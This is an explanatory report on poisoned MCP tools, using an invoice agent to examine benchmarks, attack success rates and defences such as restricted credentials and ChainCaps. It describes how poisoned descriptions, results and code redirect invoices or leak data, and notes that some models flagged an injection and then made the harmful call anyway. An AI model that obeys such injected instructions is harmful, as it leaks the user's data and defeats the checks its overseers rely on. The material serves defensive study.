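A more practical rule lets results supply values for the steps that the employee's request requires, but not add new steps. The address could then go into send_invoice, while a request for old correspondence would need the employee's approval. The application, not the model, has to enforce this rule. The rule is harder to apply to open-ended requests such as "deal with this morning's post", where nobody can list the necessary steps in advance. It also doesn't stop false data, because the agent makes the call the employee wanted but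 with a wrong value in it.

Writing to memory should count as an action too. MITRE recommends recording the source of every memory update and keeping earlier versions, so that someone can quarantine or reverse a suspicious entry. The wholesaler could also forbid agents from storing account numbers or payment rules. An agent would then have to check the approved supplier list each time, which adds one lookup.

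### Reconciling destinations

A tool that redirects its output can still report the intended destination. The nightly program that compares the mail account's log with the calls to send_invoice could therefore also check other records that the tools cannot edit, such as the bank statement and the shared folder's access log.

The program should look for reported deliveries with no matching record, which suggest that the output went somewhere else, and for records with no matching request, which suggest an extra copy. Counting only the expected deliveries would miss an extra copy, because the accountant still receives the daily export as usual. For payments, the program should compare the account number on the bank statement with the one on the approved supplier list, since the payee's name may look right even when the account number is wrong.

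Like the mail log, these records don't show copies made on a vendor's own server, and they show a redirection only after the first loss.

To find the cause of a mismatch, an investigator needs the agent's raw tool results as well as its summaries. MITRE recommends logging an agent's intermediate steps, including its tool use and data access. These logs will contain customer details and perhaps passwords, so the wholesaler has to restrict access to them and decide how long to keep them.

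### Evidence of real attacks

MITRE rated poisoned responses as only "Feasible" in July 2026. Later reports describe real attacks on agents. These attacks resemble poisoned responses but differ in where the harmful content came from.

TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* reports that the company Forever Security found a file in a customer's downloads folder with instructions for agents to install malware and send out login tokens. The researchers suspect that a compromised website put it there, but could not confirm this. A tool that returned the file's contents would have been working correctly. The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) reports malicious servers disguised as tools for cryptocurrency exchanges. They started their malware before the agent's first tool call, so the attack did not depend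 on what any tool returned.

Hostile web pages are a better-documented source of instructions in results. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) reports that Google found a 32% rise in malicious instructions on public web pages between November 2025 and February 2026. The security company Forcepoint found a page that gave complete details of a PayPal payment, aimed at agents able to make payments. These pages show that attackers want to steer agents through what they read, but even an unaltered browsing tool would return their text.

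Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* gives OX Security's combined figure for prompt injection and tool poisoning, which has no separate count for poisoned responses. Poisoned responses are also harder for outsiders to find than hostile web pages. Google can scan billions of public pages, but a tool's poisoned response may exist only in one customer's logs, and a remote server can send everyone else a clean one.

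## Testing how often an agent obeys a poisoned tool

Researchers measure how often agents obey poisoned tools by connecting the tools to agents and recording what the agents do. Reports of real attacks can't be used for this because they rarely count failed attempts. Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of valid test runs in which the agent did what the attacker intended. Published rates range from 0.4% to nearly 100%, partly because models differ and partly because researchers use different attacks and count success differently.

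### The 2025 benchmark

*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) is the first large benchmark for tool poisoning, built from 45 working MCP servers with 353 genuine tools. In each of its 1,348 cases, an agent received an ordinary request and had access to a real server's tools plus one poisoned tool. The poisoned tool never had to run, because its description contained instructions for the agent to do harm with a trusted tool, for instance by changing the recipient of an email.

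The attacks succeeded in 36.5% of valid runs on average across 20 model settings, and most often against OpenAI's o1-mini (72.8%). Attacks that changed a parameter in a call the user wanted had the highest average rate, at 46.7%. Wang and colleagues suggest that these attacks are harder for models to detect because the call itself matches the request. Claude 3.7 Sonnet explicitly refused more often than any other model, but in fewer than 3% of cases. When an attack failed, it was usually because the model ignored the malicious text.

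The researchers scored the tool call the model produced and did not check what happened afterwards. They also counted an attack as a failure if the model called the poisoned tool itself, because that is less stealthy. This accounted for 18.9% of the failures they analysed. A defender would count many of these as breaches, because the values in such a call go to the attacker's server.

The benchmark is hard to repeat on a new model because it comes with labelled results but no scoring program. *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (2026) reports that only 203 of the 1,348 cases contained the signals an automatic scorer needed.

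Test results also depend on whether the attack was written for tool descriptions. Wang and colleagues took attacks that other researchers had written for tool results and put them in tool descriptions. Against one Qwen3 model, these attacks succeeded 0.1% of the time, compared with 41.8% for attacks written for descriptions. The text written for tool results did not specify when the agent should act, so the model rarely followed it. A firm that tested its agent with such text could wrongly conclude that the agent was safe.

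### A test that checks what happened

*MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, a paper by Shaikh and Montaruli for a November 2026 workshop, examines whether agents carried out the harmful action. Shaikh and Montaruli combined 12 frameworks (software for building agents), 18 models and 45 attack scenarios, for a total of 9,720 combinations. They ran the tests on 22–24 July.

Each agent had access to a malicious server and to a legitimate server with five tools for handling files and web requests. A shared folder held a planted secret, and a canary web server stood in for the attacker. The agent then received a harmless task.

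The researchers counted an attack as successful if they found either of two independent signs. One was a sent tool call that contained the canary's address or the secret, or that read a canary file. The other was a request in the canary server's own log. They also checked 1,259 transcripts by hand.

The attacks succeeded in 2,113 of 9,215 valid runs, or 22.9%. The successes fall into three groups by strength of evidence:

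| Evidence | Successful runs | Share of successes |
|---|---|---|
| The canary server received the secret | 255 | 12.1% |
| The canary server received a request without the secret | 487 | 23.0% |
| The agent sent a harmful call, but the canary server received nothing | 1,371 | 64.9% |

The secret therefore provably reached the canary server in only 2.8% of valid runs (255 of 9,215). That figure probably underestimates the harm, because in 1,067 runs in the weakest group, the agent called a tool on the malicious server, which recorded the call but was not built to contact the canary. A real attacker would have received whatever the call contained. The 22.9% may be too high, because it includes 290 runs where the agent read a canary file but sent nothing out.

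Attacks on how a model fills in a tool's parameters succeeded most often, in 51.9% of runs. Attacks through tool descriptions succeeded in 27.2%, attempts to carry an instruction from one phase of work to another in 18.2%, and attempts to poison the agent's memory in 11.5%. The parameter figure is based on 208 valid runs and the cross-phase figure on 209. Each scenario has at most 216 combinations of framework and model, so these counts imply that each figure comes from a single scenario. The 51.9% rate may therefore not hold for other attacks on parameters.

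The memory and cross-phase figures also don't show whether an instruction lasts into a later session, because every run was a single exchange. The two-session experiment by Xie and colleagues, in which 41.9% of attempts affected the second session, is better evidence on this.

The rate of obedience varied far more between models than between frameworks. Claude Fable 5 obeyed the poisoned tool in 2 of 465 valid runs (0.4%), Claude Opus 4.8 in 8 of 530 (1.5%), and Amazon Nova Pro in 245 of 493 (49.7%). With all models combined, nine of the 12 frameworks had rates between 23.4% and 26.1%. But some individual models varied widely between frameworks. The rate for Llama 4 Maverick varied by 36.5 percentage points among the same nine, so a firm should test the exact combination of model and framework it uses.

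A model can also recognise an attack and still carry it out. In four of the ten successful attacks on Claude Sonnet 5, the model wrote that it had found a prompt injection and then made the harmful call. A test that looked for warnings in the model's text would have counted these runs as safe. In another benchmark, the Agent Security Bench, between 5% and 28% of the successful attacks also included a refusal, according to *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks*.

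### Whether capable models are more susceptible

Wang and colleagues concluded that more capable models are often more susceptible, because the attack exploits their skill at following instructions. Their best evidence comes from testing Alibaba's Qwen3 models with and without step-by-step reasoning. Averaged over four model sizes, the attack success rate was 44.5% with reasoning and 15.0% without it. The evidence on size is weaker, because the rate did not rise steadily as the models got larger. With reasoning on, the rates from the smallest model to the largest were 41.8%, 27.1%, 58.5% and 50.6%.

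*When the Manual Lies* (2026) reports that the five most capable models it tested carried out the attack in more than 89% of cases, and that GPT-4o did so almost every time. Some weaker models failed because they could not complete an attack with several steps. Attacks using altered versions of familiar tools succeeded more often than those using newly introduced tools (95.2% against 82.8%), which suggests that an attacker gains from taking over a tool already in use. However, *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) reports a tool poisoning rate of only 25.1% for GPT-4o. Such different results for the same model make it unreliable to compare models across studies.

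The July tests fit the claim poorly. Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 had rates below 2%, while the older Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 had rates of 12.5% and 14.5%. Mistral's models showed the opposite pattern, with the rate rising from 21.6% for Mistral Large 2 to 43.7% for its successor, Mistral Large 3. Shaikh and Montaruli think each provider's investment in safety training matters more than a model's size or age. This is plausible, but they did not measure that investment.

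A low rate can also mean that a model is bad at using tools. DeepSeek-R1 had a rate of 70.9% in MCPTox but only 3.6% in the July tests. The gap may be due to different attacks and scoring, but the model may also have failed to finish its tasks. Shaikh and Montaruli did not measure how well each model completed its tasks without poisoning, so their results don't show whether a model with a low rate resisted the attack or just used tools badly.

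A public competition provides broader evidence about injected text, although its attacks came through web pages, files and tool results rather than tool definitions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 272,000 attempts by 464 people against 13 models. To succeed, an attack had to cause the harmful action and usually stay hidden from the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The correlation between a model's score on difficult science questions and its attack success rate was −0.31, too weak with 13 models to rule out chance (p = 0.3). When the researchers reran successful attacks, Kimi K2's attack success rate was 30% with reasoning and 35% without, so reasoning seemed to help. The Qwen3 models had shown the opposite effect.

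Models from the same family can rank differently from one test to another. In OpenAI's own tests of indirect injection, GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of three variants, had a slightly higher failure rate (3.77%) than the other two (3.32% and 2.94%), according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. On another benchmark, Sol did better than the others, according to an Anthropic document quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

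Newer models don't help equally against every kind of attack. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) compares two generations of models on tools that web pages offer to agents. Attacks that exploited the way pages register tools succeeded at least 94% of the time on average in both generations. Some attacks that relied on misleading descriptions became less effective against the newer models, and in one case the success rate fell from 74% to 59%. These results make a model's capability a poor guide to its resistance, so buyers should look for tests of the specific model against the kind of attack that worries them.

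### What a low success rate leaves out

The July tests used a server whose tools were poisoned from the start, so they do not show what happens when a tool works properly for months and then changes, or whether an application would ask for approval again. If *When the Manual Lies* is right about familiar tools, agents could obey a poisoned tool more often when it was previously trusted.

The scenarios also came from published techniques or extended them, and every model faced the same ones. Some models may have been trained on similar attacks, while a real attacker can design an attack for a specific model. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested attacks designed for an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one succeeded 81% of the time.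 The model is old, but the result suggests that a low success rate for known attacks may not hold for new ones.

These figures don't cover hidden code in a tool, which runs no matter which model calls the tool. The tests also counted only attacks that aimed to leak data, not those that insert false account numbers or alter records. They didn't measure how long a poisoned tool would keep working before someone noticed, which matters a great deal for an attack meant to persist.

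### From one use to a hundred

Even a low success rate per use can make a successful attack likely when an agent uses a tool many times. If each use has the same, independent chance of a successful attack, the formula for repeated test calls, 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ, also gives the chance of at least one success in n uses. At the 1.5% measured for Claude Opus 4.8, the chance over 100 uses is 1 − 0.985¹⁰⁰, or about 78%. A wholesaler that sends 20 invoices a day would reach 100 uses in a working week. At the 0.4% measured for Claude Fable 5, the chance would still be 33%.

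The calculation assumes that runs are independent, which is doubtful. Shaikh and Montaruli ran all their tests twice and got the same verdict in 93.5% of combinations. If every run had an independent 22.9% chance of success, the two verdicts would have matched only about 65% of the time (0.229² + 0.771²). Giving each model its own success rate raises this to about 70%. So a particular poisoned tool seems to work nearly always or nearly never on a particular agent. The evidence for Opus 4.8 alone is weaker, because two independent runs with a 1.5% success rate would agree 97% of the time.

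In the extreme case, the attack would succeed on every use of 1.5% of poisoned tools and never on the rest. The chance of at least one success in 100 uses of a single tool would then be 1.5% instead of 78%. The average would still be 1.5 successes per 100 uses, but all of them would occur at the few firms with those tools. Real use probably falls between these extremes, since employees' requests vary more than repeated runs of one test.

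Tests with repeated attempts support the same conclusion, though they cover prompt injection in general, not only poisoned tools. The table uses figures from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, from VentureBeat, and from the document quoted by Schneier on Security. The fourth column applies the formula to the rate for one attempt.

| Model | Success at one attempt | Number of attempts | Expected if independent | Observed |
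|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

The observed rate is lower than the formula predicts in every row, and the gap is largest after many attempts. Repetition still helps the attacker considerably. An attacker who can test poisoned descriptions on the same model beforehand can also discard the ones that fail, so the one that reaches the wholesaler may work far more often than average.

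### A defender's own test

Published rates may not apply to the wholesaler's agent, because a model's resistance depends on the environment it works in. VentureBeat reports that the same attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment but often succeeded through a graphical interface. The wholesaler could test its own agent as follows.

1. **Copy the agent to an isolated environment.** Use the same model version, application, instructions and set of tools, but no real accounts.
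2. **Plant canary data.** Reuse the canaries and the recording mail server from the test of the tool's code, and add invented letters and a web server that logs every request.
3. **Make a clean twin of each poisoned tool.** The two versions of send_invoice should have the same name and code and differ only in the definition or result under test. Shaikh and Montaruli have released their 45 scenarios, which can supply the poisoned versions. Include added parameters, altered descriptions, shadowing and misleading results.
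4. **Use ordinary tasks.** Take 20 typical requests from employees, such as sending invoice 1042 to the bakery. Some should combine two jobs, because in *MCP Pitfall Lab* tool poisoning succeeded in 28.3% of runs with single requests and 16.8% with compound ones.
5. **Repeat each task with both versions.** Clear the conversation, memory and files between runs. In a separate set of runs, keep the memory and files and replace the poisoned tool with its twin before a second session, to see whether the influence lasts.
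6. **Record the actions that the agent carried out.** Save each call the model requested, each call the application sent, and everything that reached the canary servers. A harmful call counts as a success even if the model also wrote a warning.
7. **Report results by type of attack and by consequence.** Keep errors separate. Repeat the test when the model, the application or its instructions change.

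Testing the agent with the clean twin helps show whether a low attack rate reflects resistance or a general inability to complete tasks. Suppose the agent completes 95 of 100 tasks with the clean tool and leaks canary data in two of 100 runs with the poisoned one. It is competent and seems fairly resistant to those attacks. If it completed only 40 tasks with the clean tool, the same leak rate would be much weaker evidence of resistance. If canary data also leaks with the clean tool, something other than the poisoned text is causing those leaks.

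A program should do the scoring where possible, because poisoned text in a transcript could also mislead a language model scoring it. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes open-source testing tools from Tencent that account for this risk. Their auditor for MCP servers uses a language model to examine the source code or the running server, but treats everything it reads as untrusted. A separate module tests an agent through conversation and uses canary tokens to confirm leaks.

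The number of different attacks matters more than the total number of runs. If 300 independent runs produced no success, the wholesaler could be 95% confident that the true rate was below 1%. But if all 300 used the same poisoned description, the wholesaler would learn little about any other. Testing 60 descriptions five times each would be better. If none of them worked, up to about 5% of similar descriptions might still work. The true uncertainty is larger, because that figure assumes the 60 are a random sample of what an attacker might write, and they are not.

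Average rates can also hide the most damaging attacks. CAISI tested five tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to running a malicious script, and the average success rate was 57%. After 25 attempts at each attack, the average rose to 80%. The script task had a high success rate and could do far more damage than the email. The wholesaler should therefore report a leaked customer list separately from a message that reached the wrong address.

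### Why models may never resist every injection

Better training has lowered attack success rates, but Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* that it cannot bring them to zero without a trade-off. Their argument starts from the observation that whether an action is right often depends on facts outside the text. Suppose the customer lookup returns a note that the head of accounts has approved sending the bakery's invoices to an auditor. The agent should send them if the note is true but not if an attacker invented it, and the note reads the same either way.

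The proof compares an attack with an honest request. The agent sees exactly the same information in both cases, including its memory, its tool results and the outcome of any checks, so it must obey with the same probability p in both. Its chance of wrongly obeying the attack is p, and its chance of wrongly refusing the honest request is 1 − p. These add up to 1, so at least one of them must be 50% or more, however the developer trained the model. An agent that always refuses is safe from this attack but also refuses every genuine request.

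The result applies only when an attacker can produce a situation that looks identical to an honest one, and the action is right in one case and wrong in the other under some agreed rule. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian state that an additional check can remove the ambiguity, and that they have not proved that such pairs exist in every deployment. The theorem also doesn't establish how common these pairs are. Shaikh and Montaruli cite it as an impossibility result, which is fair only if readers keep these conditions in mind.

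The paper's experiments suggest that such situations are easy to create for at least some agents. An email assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 received messages that falsely claimed the user had authorised a reply. The original messages worked in 0.67% of cases. When a second copy of the same model kept rewriting them in response to the assistant's behaviour, the attack eventually succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios. However, the assistant had instructions to send emails without asking the user first, which ruled out the most obvious check. The false claims also came in emails, so the rates may differ for tool definitions.

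In newer tests, attacks on Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, which adds that OpenAI had said prompt injection may never be fully solved. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of attacks, 129 failures would be compatible with a true success rate of up to 2.3%. The result also doesn't contradict the theorem, because a model can learn to reject suspicious-looking text and still be unable to tell a true approval from a false one with the same wording.

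For send_invoice, the wholesaler can often supply the missing fact by having the application check every recipient against an independent list of approved addresses. This check distinguishes a false claim about the auditor from a true one, so the theorem no longer applies to that pair. Some claims can't be checked this way, such as a note that a customer urgently needs a copy at a new address. An employee can phone the customer, but an agent working alone has to risk either delaying a genuine request or sending an invoice to an attacker.

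## Limiting the damage, and the dispute over who is responsible

A poisoned tool may get past every review, and even a model that usually resists poisoned text will sometimes follow it. A defender can still limit in advance what such a tool could reach. The wholesaler does this by restricting what each tool may read, where it may send data, and which other tools share its context. Ordinary software enforces these limits outside the model, so they hold even when the model follows the poisoned text.

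### Five limits on the invoice agent

The table applies five limits to the wholesaler's agent and shows what each does against the three kinds of poisoning.

| Limit | Rule for the invoice agent | Definition poisoning | Implementation poisoning | Response poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow credentials | send_invoice can read invoice PDFs and send mail, but cannot read letters or the mailbox | Little help, because the model can fetch letters with another tool | Confines altered code to invoices and outgoing mail | Little help, because the model can fetch letters with another tool |
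| Permitted recipients | An invoice may go only to the address on file for that customer | Stops a redirected invoice or an extra copy | Stops a blind copy only if the mail service enforces a rule | Stops a false address from the customer lookup |
| Restricted network | Tools on the wholesaler's machines may contact only the accounts system and the mail service | Stops an upload to an unknown web address | Stops a direct upload, but not a blind copy | Stops an upload to an unknown web address |
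| Unique tool names | The application refuses a second tool called send_invoice | Stops an impostor with that name | Stops the impostor's code from running | Stops the impostor's answers, but not false ones from the real tool |
| Separation | Tools from unknown publishers run in a second agent without customer data | Keeps their descriptions away from send_invoice | Keeps their code away from customer files | Keeps their results out of the invoice agent's context |

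**Narrow credentials** limit what an altered tool can reach. A credential is the password or token that a tool presents to another system. If every tool uses the employee's login, altered code in any of them can read whatever the employee can. The NSA describes this problem with the MCP server for GitHub, which users gave blanket access. A malicious or compromised tool could read a private code repository and publish its contents in a public one.

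Separate credentials mean more administration. With two for each of its 20 tools, the wholesaler would have 40 to issue, renew and revoke. Permissions also tend to grow over time, a risk listed as "scope creep" in the *MCP Top 10*, a list still in beta from the software security foundation OWASP. Separate credentials also fail if all the tools run under one user account, because altered code may then read another tool's credentials from the disk. The NSA recommends isolating each tool with operating system features such as AppArmor on Linux or AppContainers on Windows.

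The wholesaler needs to check for permitted recipients in both the agent's application and the mail service. The application can compare the recipient the model chose with the address on file for the customer, but it cannot detect a blind copy that the tool's code adds later. The mail service receives the final list of recipients and could refuse any address that belongs to no customer, but it may not have information about whose invoice is attached.

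The limit causes a delay whenever a customer's address is new. If one invoice in 20 goes to a new address, an employee has to verify about one address a day. The limit fails if the attacker can edit the customer file. It also doesn't stop confidential text from being sent in a message to a permitted address, or a remote tool from keeping copies on its own server.

The NSA recommends restricting network access with a filtering proxy, a program that allows outgoing connections only to addresses on an approved list. Someone has to update the list when a vendor moves its service, and a tool for browsing the open web cannot work with a short list.

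The filter also has to permit the server of every remote tool in use, including a poisoned one. This gap is serious because about half of the successful attacks (1,067 of 2,113) in the tests reported in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* were recorded as calls to a tool on the malicious server itself. The filter lets the data through if such a server is remote, but it can still stop a server on the wholesaler's own machine from passing the data on.

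Refusing duplicate tool names requires little more than occasionally renaming a legitimate tool. The NSA notes that MCP clients often lack a way to identify each tool uniquely or a strict rule for choosing between two tools with the same name. Pydantic AI, the framework that refuses duplicates, had an attack success rate of 16.6% in Shaikh and Montaruli's tests. Excluding the 250 runs that the name check stopped before any model was involved, the rate was 25.0% (123 of 492), close to that of most other frameworks. An attacker can avoid this defence by picking an unused name.

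**Separation of untrusted tools.** The NSA suggests grouping tools by the sensitivity of the data they handle, and running servers locally when the data is private. The wholesaler could give one agent the invoice tools and another the tools from unknown publishers. Of the five limits, this one protects most against all three kinds of poisoning, but it is the least convenient. An employee who needs an exchange rate from an outside tool for an invoice has to copy it from one agent to the other. Copying the second agent's whole answer would also copy any hidden instruction, so the wholesaler should let only the number through. Separation also can't protect against a trusted tool that later becomes malicious. The send_invoice tool, for example, has to be grouped with the customer data because it needs the invoices to work.

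### What a person can check before a call

Many applications can ask a person to confirm a call. This helps only if the person sees which tool and server will receive the call, the complete arguments, and something to compare them with. An employee who sees only an email address may not know whether it belongs to the bakery. If the dialog also shows the address on file and marks any difference, the employee can make an informed decision. The dialog should also point out any step the employee's request did not require, such as mailing a second copy to an archive.

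Even a complete confirmation dialog leaves out the tool description that prompted the call. Agno, one of the frameworks in the July tests, can require confirmation before a tool runs, but Shaikh and Montaruli point out that it does not inspect the description. If a poisoned description claims that company policy requires an archive copy, the employee sees a well-formed call to a plausible address. The model's explanation may also repeat the false policy.

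An application cannot determine which words in the context produced the call, but it could search the context for the recipient's address and show where it appears. An address that appears only in another tool's description would be a strong warning sign. The search would miss attacks in which the model builds the address from parts.

The dialog also does not show what the code will do, so it would not reveal a backdoor like the one in postmark-mcp. Confirmation can limit definition and response poisoning when the harm is visible in the arguments, but it does almost nothing against implementation poisoning.

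Frequent prompts also lead to consent fatigue. A user who had to confirm each of 20 invoices a day would see 100 prompts in a working week. If the application asked only when the recipient differed from the address on file, the user would see about five a week at the rate assumed above.

### Permissions that can only shrink

Limits on individual tools can fail when an agent uses the tools together. *ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a salary spreadsheet, fetches industry figures from the web, summarises both and emails the summary to a distribution list. Each step is permitted, but the outgoing email contains salary data meant for internal use. The researchers call this permission laundering.

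Their system, ChainCaps, gives every piece of data a budget, which is the set of actions and destinations the agent may still use it for. When a tool t produces an output y from the inputs x₁ to xₖ, the output's budget is

B(y) = Pass(t) ∩ B(x₁) ∩ … ∩ B(xₖ).

Pass(t) is the widest budget the tool's output may have, and ∩ keeps only the permissions found in every set. Combining data can therefore remove permissions but never add any. A proxy between the agent and its tools checks each call that has an outside effect. It blocks the call unless every piece of data that contributed to it has permission for that effect, or the call carries a signed, single-use exemption.

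Suppose the wholesaler's agent may show the bakery's letters to employees but not email them, and may both show invoice 1042 to employees and email it to the bakery. A poisoned description causes the model to copy the letters into the invoice email. The only permission the letters and the invoice share is being shown to employees, so the proxy blocks the email without having to detect the poisoned description.

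The proxy cannot determine which parts of the context influenced the model's next call, so it also keeps one budget for the whole context. Once the agent has read the letters, this budget may also block an unrelated invoice. Resetting the budget between tasks reduced false alarms on difficult legitimate tasks from 45% to 20%, a rate that would still be a nuisance in daily work.

The researchers tested five models on 56 attack tasks and 26 legitimate ones, running each task three times with ChainCaps and three times without. ChainCaps cut attack success rates from 25.2–67.8% to 0–4.8%. The agents still completed 96% to 100% of the legitimate tasks, and the proxy added a median of 0.13 milliseconds to each call. The remaining failures included cases where the agent wrote a script to run later or passed data through a chain of system commands, which the proxy could not fully monitor.

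The team also replayed recorded attacks against models of two earlier systems, the label-based Fides and PFI, which isolates individual tool calls. On the GPT-5.1 recordings, ChainCaps blocked 59.5% of attacks, the Fides model 16.1%, and the PFI model 10.1%. The models captured only the central idea of each system, so the results cannot be used to rank the complete systems.

ChainCaps's results depended heavily on its manifests, the files that specify what each tool may do and how sensitive its data is. In a separate test, manifests written by experts blocked every attack without stopping legitimate work. Those written with a checklist blocked 90.9% of attacks. Naive ones blocked 27.3%, and the agent completed half of its legitimate tasks. These percentages are consistent with a test of as few as 11 attacks, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but the gap between expert and naive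 manifests is large. A firm that installs ChainCaps but writes its manifests carelessly could have a less useful agent that is still easy to attack.

Jiang and colleagues exclude compromised tool servers from their guarantee. ChainCaps can limit what the agent does with other tools under a poisoned tool's influence, but it can't limit what the poisoned tool's own code does. A backdoored send_invoice would receive a permitted invoice through the proxy and then add the blind copy. A malicious publisher could also declare overly broad permissions in a tool's manifest, so the wholesaler should write or review the manifests itself.

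### Twelve configurations without a deliberate defence

The wholesaler would have less to build if agent frameworks included such protections. Shaikh and Montaruli examined the code of 11 frameworks and counted OpenAI's API without a framework as a twelfth configuration. They traced each tool description from the server's reply to the model's context and found that every framework passed it on unchecked. None scanned for instructions, encoded text or web addresses, offered a length limit, or compared a description with its previous version.

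Some features affected the results even though they were not designed to stop tool poisoning. AG2 had the lowest attack success rate, 4.6%, because its tool-execution component rarely completed outgoing calls. The researchers warn against treating AG2 as secure, since the models still produced the harmful calls and another setup might carry them out. The framework smolagents can run code in an isolated environment, but it had the highest rate, 34.4%. Isolation limits the damage that code can do to the machine but does not keep poisoned descriptions from the model.

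The tests may also understate the accidental protection in some frameworks. For five of them, including LangChain and LlamaIndex, the researchers' test program merged the tool lists and kept the malicious definition when two names clashed, because the frameworks' connectors would otherwise fail or drop one of the definitions. In real use, such a failure might have stopped some of the 14 scenarios that reused a legitimate name. This doesn't affect the finding that no framework had a deliberate defence, because that finding comes from the code.

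### Five rejected reports

The researchers sent five reports to four organisations, which rejected them all. The reports covered only two of the audited frameworks, LangChain and Haystack. The rest concerned the official MCP software kit and Microsoft's AutoGen, a separate project from the AG2 version in the tests. Shaikh and Montaruli quote the replies only briefly, so the developers may have given further reasons.

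When the maintainers of the MCP kit received a report about tools that change after approval, they replied that the protection is "host-side review of tool calls, not a notification the attacker controls". The host is the application that contains the agent. The maintainers are right that notifications are unreliable, but reviewing calls is a weak substitute for comparing fingerprints of the tool definitions, which the host would also have to do.

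LangChain rejected two reports. In response to the first, it said that its library should pass on information exactly as the MCP server supplies it, and that this was "not the appropriate place for any sort of validation". This is a reasonable position for a library that many applications use, since a filter that blocked legitimate instructions would break harmless tools. LangChain could still offer an optional check that leaves the text unchanged. The second report was that the library silently skipped checking tool inputs against their schemas. LangChain replied that it was working as intended, which is harder to defend because checking whether an input has the declared type requires no judgement about what a description means.

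Microsoft argued that an attacker would already have to control the MCP server, and that AutoGen "explicitly documents MCP servers as trusted". Haystack's developer, deepset, similarly called the behaviour "trusted configuration behavior rather than a framework vulnerability" and expected users to vet an outside server as they would any other outside service. It also agreed to document the implications more clearly.

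This argument is strong for implementation poisoning, because a framework can't prevent a remote server from running malicious code, and the customer chooses which vendor to trust. It is weaker for definition poisoning, because trusting a calendar server to manage appointments does not mean trusting it to change the recipient of an invoice. A framework that puts the descriptions of the calendar and invoicing tools in one context gives the calendar server a way to influence the invoice. The decision to trust a server can also become outdated when its tools change.

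Shaikh and Montaruli reply that the trust these companies assume often does not exist, because servers reach users through public packages and shared configuration files. They argue that each part of the system relies on another for defence, which leaves only the model's resistance. That resistance varies widely between models and could change with any update, and no model provider guarantees it by contract. They also say that storing fingerprints, comparing definitions and scanning descriptions would add negligible delay, although their own scanner caught fewer than half of the attack scenarios.

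The researchers' term "structural accountability vacuum" is somewhat overstated, because three of the four organisations do say who is responsible. The MCP maintainers name the host application, while Microsoft and deepset name whoever connects the server. In a small firm, both duties may fall on the customer. The wholesaler can vet a vendor and restrict a mail account, but it probably cannot inspect how a framework builds the model's context. The framework's developers are better placed to check this, even if customers have to decide which tools to trust.

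### How outside guidance divides the work

The guidance that the NSA (2026) released on 20 May partly supports both sides. Like the developers, the NSA says customers have work to do. It tells organisations that adopt MCP to add their own controls, many of which they can build with ordinary proxies, firewalls and sandboxes. But it also criticises MCP's loose design and calls for clearer specifications.

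The NSA's advice on trust conflicts with Microsoft's reply about AutoGen. The NSA says that outputs should "never be treated as implicitly trusted", even when they come from already vetted components. It also says that every tool call should check its inputs against a well-defined schema, which is the kind of check at issue in LangChain's second rejection, but it does not say that LangChain's library must perform this check.

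OWASP's entry on tool poisoning covers attackers who compromise tools, plugins or their outputs to manipulate the model, which fits definition and response poisoning. Hidden code that doesn't manipulate the model, such as code that sends a blind copy, fits better under OWASP's separate entry on supply chain attacks. The tool poisoning entry describes the risk but doesn't make anyone responsible for defending against it, so it does little to settle the dispute.

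Microsoft's *MCP03*, a guide to the same OWASP entry for users of its Azure cloud service, describes a developer who finds a document summariser on GitHub. The tool's metadata contains hidden instructions that make the model leak data. Microsoft's reply about AutoGen excluded this situation by treating the server as trusted. The two positions are compatible if customers are supposed to vet the server before AutoGen connects to it, but the guide's example shows how easily a developer could choose a malicious one.

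*MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) assigns responsibility for 49 attacks by naming which of six layers should stop each one first: the model provider, the host application, the client software, the tool server, the network, or the registry and supply chain. It also names a second layer to contain the damage if the first fails. Tool poisoning falls under the registry and supply chain. For a tool that changes after approval, the second layer is the host application, because a registry can check only what the publisher submits and the harmful behaviour may appear later.

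This supports the MCP maintainers' view that the host has to act, and deepset's view that someone should vet tools before use. It gives less support to LangChain's position. The study describes the client layer, which includes software kits, as a "critical enforcement point" for validation, isolation and permissions. However, these placements rest on the researchers' judgement about who has enough visibility and authority, not on an experiment.

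Rostamzadeh and colleagues also compared 13 existing defences and found that 11 cover tool poisoning. "Cover" means that a defence could detect, block or limit the attack, not that anyone measured how often it does. Shaikh and Montaruli's scanner would probably count as covering tool poisoning, despite its many misses.

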